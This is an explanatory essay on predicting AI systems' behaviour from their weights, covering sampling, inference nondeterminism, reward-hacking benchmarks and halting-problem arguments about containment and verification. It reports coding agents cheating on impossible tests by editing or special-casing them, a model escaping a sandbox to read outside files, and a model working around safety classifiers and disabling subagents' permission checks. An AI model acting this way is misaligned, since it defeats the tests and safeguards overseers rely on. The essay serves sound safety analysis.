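# Predicting what an AI system will do from its neural network's weights, and how predicting its values differs from predicting its outputs

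## What a network's weights are and what can be predicted from them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as continuing a text, and then the weights stay fixed. Together with the architecture, which is the plan of operations that uses them, they define everything the network computes. A developer who has the weights can read any of them, but this explains very little. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats a saying of his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, and then mostly find out what they have made by running it.

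Amodei thinks this ignorance makes harmful behaviour hard to rule out, because developers cannot predict it. How much anyone could predict from the weights depends a good deal on what they are trying to predict and on how a network uses its weights to produce text.

### From weights to words and actions

Language models work on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The network turns each token in a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, much of it multiplication by weights. The intermediate numbers are called activations and, unlike the weights, they depend on the text being processed. Most current language models are transformers, in which an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the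 last token's list, so that this list can reflect the whole text.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy version of the last step. A customer has written "refund order please", and the model has only four candidate tokens, each of which stands for something a support agent might do: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Suppose the final activations are (1.0, 0.5). The weights hold one fixed list for each candidate, and for "look up" that list is (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5, the raw score (or logit) of that candidate. The other three score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

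$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. With the toy scores and a temperature of 1, "look up" gets about 64% of the probability, "escalate" 20%, "clarify" 14% and "deny" 2%. At temperature 0.5, the share of "look up" rises to 87%. At temperature 2, it falls to 45%, and "deny" rises to 8%.

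A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks the token. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number, and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. A draw of 0.70 falls in the second stretch at temperature 1, so the agent escalates the case, but it falls in the first stretch at temperature 0.5, so the agent looks up the order. The draws are pseudo-random, meaning that a deterministic algorithm produces them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. At temperature zero, the decoder usually makes no draw and takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

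The chosen token is added to the text, and the calculation runs again to choose the next one. The tokens added by the time this loop stops make up the answer. In an agent, a second loop runs around the first. A program reads the model's output as an action, such as a file edit or a database query, carries it out, and adds the result to the text for the next round. A small difference in wording can matter much more here than in a chat. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two queries, one selecting customers whose status is "active" and the other selecting those whose status is "active" or "pending", which differ by only a few tokens but return different sets of customers.

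### Prediction by running a copy

Once the seed is fixed, this process is deterministic. Hydari and Iqbal argue this by induction. Two copies of a model with the same weights, text and random state compute the same probabilities and draw the same random number. They therefore pick the same token and start the next step with the same text. Anyone who has the weights can therefore "predict" an output perfectly by running a second copy under the same conditions.

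This kind of prediction takes as much computation as the run it predicts. It also covers only one input and one seed, whereas developers want to know about inputs that nobody has typed yet. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens. With an agent, the run itself may also do damage. Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, but sandboxes can have vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited one during an outside partner's tests and read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. Developers would therefore like to use the weights to make predictions that take less computation than a run, are safer than a run, or hold for inputs no one has tried.

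Running a copy can also fail to predict a model's answer in practice, because the same prompt at temperature zero can produce different answers on an ordinary server. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

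The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them affects the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The order of the additions depends on the load on the server, which processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the size of the batch changes, the order can change too, which shifts the last digits of the scores. Thinking Machines Lab reject the popular explanation that the parallel cores of a graphics chip (GPU) scramble the additions by finishing in an unpredictable order. They rule this out as the cause here because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives an identical result every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the resulting differences in text to near-ties. When two tokens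 have almost equal scores, a tiny shift can swap their order, and the texts diverge from there.

It is less clear how often this happens. The count of 80 comes from one prompt and one model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a smaller trial that ran one prompt through the model Qwen3-8B in five batch arrangements. Only the batch of eight produced a different text, starting at token 58. The trial shows that the text can change but doesn't estimate how often. Hardware also affects the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The outputs varied, though 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, are affected most, because an early rounding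 difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

Engineers can remove the batch effect if they accept slower service. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. A test job on a smaller model slowed from 26 seconds to 42 with the better of their two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later implementation. That implementation also lets users set a seed for each request, so that outputs repeat even above temperature zero. Numerical variation therefore does not, in principle, limit prediction. But predicting the exact text from an ordinary commercial service would require information about its hardware and its other customers' traffic, which the weights do not contain.

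### Four targets of prediction

"Predicting what a model will do" can mean at least four different things, which we can distinguish with one example. A coding agent receives a software project with one failing test and an instruction to make the test pass. It can fix the faulty code, edit or delete the test, or leave the fault in place and add a line that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer, which is called special-casing.

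The most detailed prediction gives the agent's patch character by character. Running a second copy of the network produces this exact-output prediction, but most people don't need that much detail, since two patches that differ only in their variable names may be equally good. Often a coarse-grained prediction is enough, which gives only the broad class of behaviour, such as whether the agent will repair the code or edit the test.

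*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures something close to how often an agent alters the test instead of the code. The researchers changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and instructed agents to put the specification first. An agent can then pass only by taking a shortcut, which they count as cheating. When they changed one expected value in the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which contains realistic multi-file software problems, and on 2.9% of tasks from LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic problems. When the tests contradicted each other, changing only the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on LiveCodeBench from 92% to 1%. A frequency therefore describes how a network behaves on a stated mix of tasks and prompts. If the mix in use differs from the mix in testing (a distribution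 shift), the measured rate may no longer apply.

The measured rate of a behaviour also depends on how the behaviour is defined. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Every cheat was a special case written into the code, and none left an edited test behind. Sonnet's rate would therefore have been zero if cheating had been defined only as altering tests. Earlier Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated mostly by editing tests, but they did so on SWE-bench tasks, so we can't tell whether the models changed or only the tasks did.

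*SpecBench* (2026) uses 30 large programming tasks to measure reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the work. The upper bound of the gap it attributes to reward hacking rises by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, warns that where rates of reward hacking fall as models improve, the hacking may only have moved to harder tasks.

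A single counterexample would refute the claim that the agent never alters a test, but no number of clean runs can prove it, because the claim covers every possible input. Sonnet edited no tests in 180 attempts. At the usual 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7% on tasks of that kind, and it guarantees nothing about other kinds of task. Serious behaviours can be much rarer than that. In Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, and launched subordinate agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At such a rate, 1,000 independent test runs would have at most about a 10% chance of producing even one case.

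Many questions about what a computer program will do across all inputs are undecidable, which means no single algorithm can answer them correctly for every program. A developer may be satisfied with a bound, a justified limit on what a system will do or how often it will do it. Amodei expects that interpretability, research that explains a network's behaviour by its weights and activations, could make it much easier to set bounds on the range of possible errors.

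The remaining target is what the agent aims at, such as working code or a passing test. A goal is, roughly, a result that a system's actions are selected to bring about across varied circumstances. Values are the standing priorities by which it ranks results and ways of acting. When the test is correct, an agent that aims at working code and one that aims at a passing test may submit the same patch, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs. Impossible tasks are informative because their tests are wrong, which makes the two agents behave differently. These tasks are not conclusive, though. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% when the prompt changed could mean that the agent aims at whatever the prompt most plainly asks for, or that it has no stable aim of this kind.

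Being able to predict one of these targets helps only partly with predicting the others. Someone who could predict the exact output for every input and seed could also work out how often the agent edits tests in any stated mix of tasks, and whether it ever does. But someone may know that the agent edits tests in 5% of cases without knowing what tomorrow's patch will look like. Similarly, someone who knew that a capable agent was aiming for a passing test could expect the test to pass without being able to write down a line of the patch. An argument that exact outputs are unpredictable therefore does not show that the other three targets are.

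### The network and the system around it

So far "the agent" has referred to both a network and an AI system. The network is the function that the weights and architecture define. An AI system is a network together with the prompts, tools, memory, other agents and sampling settings it runs with. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is on general release with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. Someone who completely understood the shared weights still could not tell from them alone whether a particular request to one of these products would go through.

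The coding agent's behavior also depends on its surroundings. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to stop and flag the task for a human, and GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. In another variant, they made the tests read-only and undid any edits before scoring. Under that rule, no agent can pass by altering the tests, whatever its weights, though it could still special-case them. It would be very hard to establish by studying the network that an agent will never pass by altering the tests.

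An agent's surroundings can also make its behavior harder to predict. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing a random seed does not keep a web page unchanged, hold a database row fixed or stop a connection from timing out. Any prediction of an agent's behavior from its weights therefore has to be conditional on what the agent will observe. For each text that reaches the network, the weights determine the probability of every possible next token, apart from the rounding effects. They do not determine which files the coding agent can open, whether it may write to the test file, or what the test run prints.

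## The halting problem, Rice's theorem and AI

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no computer program can do this for every program and every input. Several writers have used his result to argue that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system. They reason that the system is a program and no general method can predict what programs will do, so no method can rule out that this one will do harm. The mathematics is sound, but it rules out only a particular kind of safety checker, and much of the disagreement is about whether anyone needs that kind.

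### Why no program can solve the halting problem

It is often easy to see whether a program will stop. A program that counts to ten stops, and one that counts upwards with no end point doesn't. It is harder to tell for a program that goes through the even numbers above two and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that there isn't one, so nobody knows whether the program stops. Running it may never answer the question, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

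Turing's proof assumes a perfect predictor and then constructs a program that it gets wrong. Given the text of any program and an input, the predictor, H, always correctly returns either "stops" or "runs forever". The constructed program, C, takes the text of a program and uses H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. C then loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". When C runs on its own text, H is predicting what C itself will do, and C does the opposite. H is wrong whichever answer it returns, so a predictor that is always right cannot exist.

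A predictor can be right some of the time. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm can answer correctly for some inputs, although every attempted solution must fail on infinitely many others, by giving a wrong answer or none.

### From stopping to doing harm

The same limit applies to checking whether a program is safe. Take any program P, any input w, and some unsafe action such as deleting a user's files. Anyone can write a program, which we can call Trap, with just two steps:

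1. Run P on w in a closed-off environment, where P cannot touch any files.
2. Delete the user's files.

Trap deletes the files if and only if P stops on w, because it can't reach its second step until P stops. Suppose a perfect safety checker correctly determined, for every program, whether it will delete files. Running the checker on Trap would then show whether P stops on w. Since P and w could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect safety checker. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

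Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and not on how someone wrote it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. The proof again puts P in front of something else. Suppose that a program Q has the property and that a program which never outputs anything lacks it. Build a third program that first runs P on w and then treats its own input exactly as Q would. If P stops, the new program behaves just like Q and has the property. If P runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and lacks it. Deciding whether the new program has the property would therefore decide whether P stops. (If the silent program has the property,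 the proof uses a Q that lacks it.)

If a program is going to delete files, simulating it for long enough will show this, but no length of simulation can prove in general that a program never will. A checker can deal with this by sometimes answering "don't know". If it never certifies an unsafe program, it must leave some safe programs uncertified. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeepers for AI agents, states this claim in its title. Such a checker may still be very useful, since its owner can choose to run only the programs it certifies.

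### Applying the result to superintelligence and alignment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the reduction to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Their argument got a lot of press coverage when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2021. They imagine a machine whose program R takes in D, the state of the world, and acts on the result. Containing the machine means stopping it whenever R would harm people given D, and letting it act otherwise. Their proof uses a version of Trap that runs any program T on any input I and then calls a routine, HarmHumans, so a perfect harm checker would reveal whether T stops on I.

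This shows that no checker works for every program and input. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program, R, can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as data, and that its input, D, can contain any such program. Their reasoning is that R and D are arbitrarily complex. They also assume that R's language contains a harmful operation. They conclude that nobody can compute whether the machine will do harm, so nobody can contain it.

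"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" uses busy beavers to illustrate the practical difficulty of predicting what a program will do. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among simple machines that have the same number of internal states and start with a blank tape. The record five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps before it stopped, and when the paper was published, nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. The paper suggests that a superintelligence will be even harder to analyze than these tiny programs. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, although the general halting problem is still undecidable.

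*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about alignment, meaning whether a system does what its designers intend. A longer version appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The argument assumes a function that takes an input and an output and always correctly determines whether the output is acceptable. Even with this function, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible AI model, whether the model's outputs are acceptable on every input, because that is a non-trivial semantic property.

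Some writers draw much stronger conclusions. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, uses the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues as one of five grounds for giving up on complete control of superintelligent systems. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, in *PNAS Nexus*, argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) would teach students that guarantees of "aligned" behaviour "can never be total". To get from the theorems to claims like these, one needs something like the following argument:

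1. An AI system is a computer program, and so is anything that could check it.
2. No program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops.
3. For any program and input, someone can write another program that does something unsafe if and only if the first one stops.
4. So no checker can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will do something unsafe.
5. A sufficiently capable AI system can run any program.
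6. So nobody can establish that a sufficiently capable AI system is safe.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defends it by arguing that an intelligent machine must obey the laws of physics and that, as far as physicists know, no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. This applies to checkers too, so a more intelligent checker would still be subject to the theorem. Turing proved premise 2, Trap establishes premise 3, and line 4 follows from the premises.

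Fox nevertheless disputes applying Rice's theorem to traits such as being moral or contained. He develops a separate formalism for the traits of machines, in which the theorem does not generally settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. His objection doesn't make a perfect checker for file deletion possible, because Trap is a counterexample that doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. The objection matters more for traits that are hard to express in terms of inputs and outputs. The step to the conclusion in line 6 is much weaker.

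### All programs and one program

Line 4 is about a checker that works for every program, while line 6 is about one system. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable, even though no method can predict every program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, add that engineers build reliable calculators even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator.

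I think this objection defeats the argument as it stands, but it needs to be stated carefully, because Alfonseca and colleagues do not vary the program in their proof. They use one fixed program, HaltHarm, and vary its input. It's easy to show that HaltHarm can do harm on some input, but no algorithm can sort all of HaltHarm's inputs into harmful and harmless ones. So a developer can't escape the theorem just by studying a single program. HaltHarm is difficult because it runs whatever someone gives it and then does harm depending on the result, and the developer's program must also lack that feature.

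CSER says that developers could build an AI system without this feature. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a system that ran arbitrary programs for no reason would hardly count as intelligent. Turing observed that a disciplined person with paper, a pencil and a rubber is in effect a universal machine, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the calculations they do. CSER grants that AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

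Current systems come closer to satisfying premise 5 than this suggests. A language model by itself doesn't satisfy it, because deployed models have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision, so they are not universal machines in the strict sense (Agarwal 2026, *No Certificate for Alignment*). But an AI system also includes its tools and memory. Coding agents routinely write and run programs, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a language model can simulate any Turing machine if it can store data in its environment. They put the burden of proof on those who call a system safe, and say that, strictly speaking, developers can meet it only for systems that can't run every program.

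That last claim is too strong, because a system that can run any program may still provably never take some action, if no program it runs can take that action. For example, agents couldn't pass *ImpossibleBench* by altering its read-only test files. We can argue this without analysing the code an agent writes, so it doesn't matter that the code's behaviour is undecidable. The argument does assume that the file permissions work and that the system can't get around them. Trap is dangerous because its second step has permission to delete the files.

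So premise 5 has to be that a capable system can not only run any program but also take harmful actions, and that whether it takes them can depend on the result of an arbitrary computation. This is true of an agent with broad permissions that follows instructions such as "run this program and, when it finishes, delete the folder", but it doesn't have to be true of every useful system.

### Machines that have to stop

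Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem does not strictly arise for them. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without outside input, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself forever. In principle, we could therefore find out whether a program halts by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. But even one megabit of memory has about 2^1,000,000 possible states, so this method is impractical.

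Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps, with limits on the order of 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. A single pass through a neural network already takes a fixed number of operations, so it always ends. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and one could run the judge on the output for each of them, so the question is decidable, although checking usually takes far too much computation. The loop that generates tokens, however, might never produce the token that marks the end of the text, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent's outer loop may have no limit. Some developers of reasoning models even add the word "Wait" when a model would otherwise finish, to extend its reasoning.

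A fixed limit on running time removes undecidability, because a program that runs for at most k steps can read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases to check. Knowing only that a program will eventually stop is not enough. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program, P, for n steps, and deletes the user's files if P has stopped by then. This program stops for every n, but it is safe for every n only if P never stops, so deciding whether it is safe still means solving the halting problem. Melo and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that ensuring halting makes other properties decidable.

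Another suggestion is to give the system a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for time, so that the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. The system is guaranteed to stop only if it really maximises that function, and whether a trained system maximises the function its designers intended is part of what they want to find out.

Another of their proposals checks each output instead of the network. A judge examines the output before it is released and replaces it with a harmless one if it is unacceptable. This guarantees that the filtered system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the weights are, but it moves all the difficulty into the judge. If the output is a program, and the judge has to decide whether running it would ever do damage, that is the same problem the filter was supposed to avoid. The judge could reject every program it can't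 prove safe, or the system could run programs only with limited time and permissions.

Stopping makes it possible to compute whether a system is aligned, but Melo and colleagues don't claim that it makes the system aligned. They recommend building systems from components with proven properties, because such components can be combined, in ways that preserve those properties, into infinitely many systems.

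### Two attempts to extend the argument

Two papers from 2026 argue that these workarounds fail. Agarwal uses two theorems to argue that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete verifier never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable verifier has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

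One of them, the "semantic barrier", uses Rice's theorem for architectures that can simulate any program. For ordinary networks, it uses a worst-case result about how much computation verification takes, which rests on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models aren't universal machines, so the result that applies to them is the second one.

The other theorem, the "statistical barrier", is that no finite number of tests can certify behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs. Agarwal's example is a model that has a single weight θ, takes a number between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if the number is above θ. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A model with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot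 distinguish them. More generally, n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n+1) wide, where the boundary between aligned and misaligned models might lie.

This is a good argument about testing, but it has little to do with prediction from weights. Anyone who can read the weight can see that it is 0.04 and compare it with 0.05. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by running it on particular inputs.

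Agarwal's experiment illustrates the difference. It uses a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to keep its output at or above 0.5 on a square region of inputs. Interval bound propagation uses the weights to compute a guaranteed range for the output over a whole box of inputs. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive at 64% and above. Even the smallest box contains infinitely many points if we treat the inputs as real numbers, so no finite set of tests could have certified it without further assumptions. The inconclusive results are harder to interpret, because the network's 95% accuracy on a grid of test points leaves open whether its output stayed at or above 0.5 over the whole square.

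In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether any one finite system is safe. But he thinks that a general system may rewrite itself, so a guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration it could turn into. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. As before, the problem arises in moving from one case to all cases. A developer who runs one network with fixed weights and a step limit doesn't need a guarantee for all finite configurations, and someone may still be able to prove a particular statement about all of them.

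His more ambitious results concern self-modification, which he represents by a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that, for rules of a certain kind, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. From this he concludes that, even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. If so, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour could have a lasting safety certificate.

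This conclusion doesn't follow, as an example in the paper shows. In the example, a program counts as "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that gives an answer for at most the input 0. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. But if the current version is safe, the next version never is, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem also covers unsafe starting programs, and the difficulty may come entirely from not knowing whether the starting program is safe. For some other rules, the question is undecidable even when the current version is safe. No method therefore works for every self-modifying system, but this doesn't show that no changing system can have a certificate.

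A system can also keep changing its behaviour and stay provably safe. For example, an assistant could answer from a table, add a new entry every day, and reject any entry containing a command to delete files. If the table starts without such commands, it will never contain one. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting how a system can modify itself may avoid his theorem, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a system must be free to rewrite itself in arbitrary ways to count as general, which he holds to be true more or less by definition.

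Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AI systems can't help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises, and would then need a supervisor of its own. But checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If a system has to supply a proof of safety with each action, a small and well-understood program can check it. He discusses this arrangement himself, and says its drawback is that the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This limitation comes from using a checker that is sound but incomplete, and many people would accept it for potentially dangerous actions.

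*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a more limited claim than its title suggests. It says that results of this kind limit the prospects for a general procedure that certifies alignment under open-ended conditions, but do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. This seems right to me.

### Facts about a network's internal structure

Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, and many other facts about a program are easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita notes that anyone can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Anyone with a network's weights can look up a weight, count the layers, or compute the activations for a given input.

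Whether the network ever reaches a certain internal state, on any input, is undecidable in general. Melo and colleagues attribute this to Rice's theorem, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, because two programs can give the same outputs while passing through different internal states. We can prove it instead by changing the second step of Trap from deleting files to entering the state in question, then using the same reduction. For a single pass through a finite network, the question is decidable, though answering it may again take a great deal of computation.

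Sometimes a fact about a network's structure proves something about its behaviour. Suppose the weights listed for every candidate token in the toy support agent were zero. Every token would then get a score of zero, and so the same probability, whatever the input. This proof covers all inputs and is consistent with Rice's theorem, which only rules out a single method that gives a correct answer for every program.

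Useful cases are rarely this simple. Suppose researchers find a component in a coding agent that was active in all 500 recorded runs where the agent special-cased a test, and inactive in all the others. They can easily read the component's activation in the next run. But to infer from low activation that the agent isn't special-casing a test, they need to assume that it has no other way of doing so, including on inputs unlike those in the recorded runs. That assumption is a claim about behaviour on untested inputs, and it needs its own evidence or proof.

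The same distinction matters for goals. Melo and colleagues use the term "inner alignment", which usually refers to the goals a trained system actually has, but they judge it only from inputs and outputs. By their definition, an agent that aims to write working code and one that aims to pass tests would be equally aligned if they submitted the same patch for every input. If we define goals by the mechanism that selects a system's actions, Rice's theorem no longer applies directly to the question of what goals a system has. But we then need a separate argument to show which actions follow from those goals.

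### Predictions that the system can read

Turing's program C defeats the predictor by looking up the prediction about itself and doing the opposite. An AI system could do this too. Suppose a coding agent reads a forecast of whether it will fix the code or edit the tests, and always does the one that wasn't forecast. Any such forecast the agent reads will be wrong, however much the forecaster knows about the weights, and even if the agent is a very simple program.

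The agent's behaviour is still easy to predict. The forecast is part of the agent's input, and the weights determine how the agent responds to it, so someone who knows the forecast can say exactly what the agent will do, provided they don't show the agent this further prediction. The example shows only that no forecaster can show a correct forecast to a system that is set up to contradict it.

Even the published forecast can be correct if it is a probability. Suppose that the agent, on reading that it will edit the tests with probability p, edits them with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 50% is then correct. Most systems are also not set up to contradict forecasts. If an agent would fix the code whatever it read, the forecast "it will fix the code" is correct even after the agent reads it.

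Melo and colleagues use self-reference to defeat a verifier instead of a forecast. Their adversarial model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verifier returns "aligned", the model misbehaves on at least one input, and otherwise it behaves well. This proves that no verifier works for every model. To do this in practice, the model would need both the verifier's code and enough computing power to run it. A developer can rule out this particular trick by limiting the model to fewer steps than the verifier needs.

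*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) concludes that if a well-behaved AI system is accurate and trusted at verifying whether programs enter "harmful" states, it can't be a human-level reasoner at that task. For example, a program G could consult such a checker about G itself, enter a harmful state if the checker returns "harmless", and stop safely if the checker returns "harmful" or declines to answer. A checker that never gives a wrong answer has to decline, so G is harmless. A person who trusts the checker's accuracy can work this out, but the checker can't return that answer. A second checker can, because G doesn't consult it. Every checker has programs like G that it can't classify, but these may differ from one checker to another.

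Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use self-reference to argue that no simple algorithm can predict whether a particular system will act safely. If there were one, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and know the result of its own deliberation in advance. But they claim that no intelligent system can predict that result with certainty. They admit that they have no argument from first principles for this claim and rely on its intuitive plausibility.

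They also accept that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. The argument therefore depends on the safety algorithm being simpler than the system, so that the system can run it and cut its own deliberation short. But developers could use an algorithm that takes more computation than the system has. Developers may also need only a coarse-grained prediction, which doesn't obviously conflict with deliberation. For example, a host who hasn't yet chosen between pasta and ratatouille can be quite sure she won't decide to poison her guests.

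## Why checking a finite network can still be infeasible

If a developer limits the length of a model's inputs, the number of possible inputs is finite, so someone could in principle check them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, different inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36.

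This number alone doesn't prove that the task is infeasible, because there may be a shortcut. Suppose a very simple network gives each token a fixed number and adds up the numbers for the whole text, and an agent deletes a file whenever the total passes some limit. To find out whether any 1,000-token text would trigger a deletion, we only have to multiply the largest of the 100,000 numbers by 1,000 and compare the result with the limit. Anyone who thinks checking real networks is infeasible therefore has to argue that no such shortcut exists for them. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has methods for making this kind of argument.

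### NP-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n², and in exponential time if it grows like 2^n. For n = 300, n² is 90,000 and 2^n is about 2 × 10^90. A problem is called tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and intractable otherwise.

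NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a large sudoku has a solution is an example, because a filled-in grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

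The question "does any input of up to 1,000 tokens make this network misbehave?" is in NP, because anyone who has such an input can prove that the answer is yes by running the network on it once. The claim that no such input exists is in co-NP. No single input can prove this claim, and most computer scientists believe that some true claims of this kind have no short proof.

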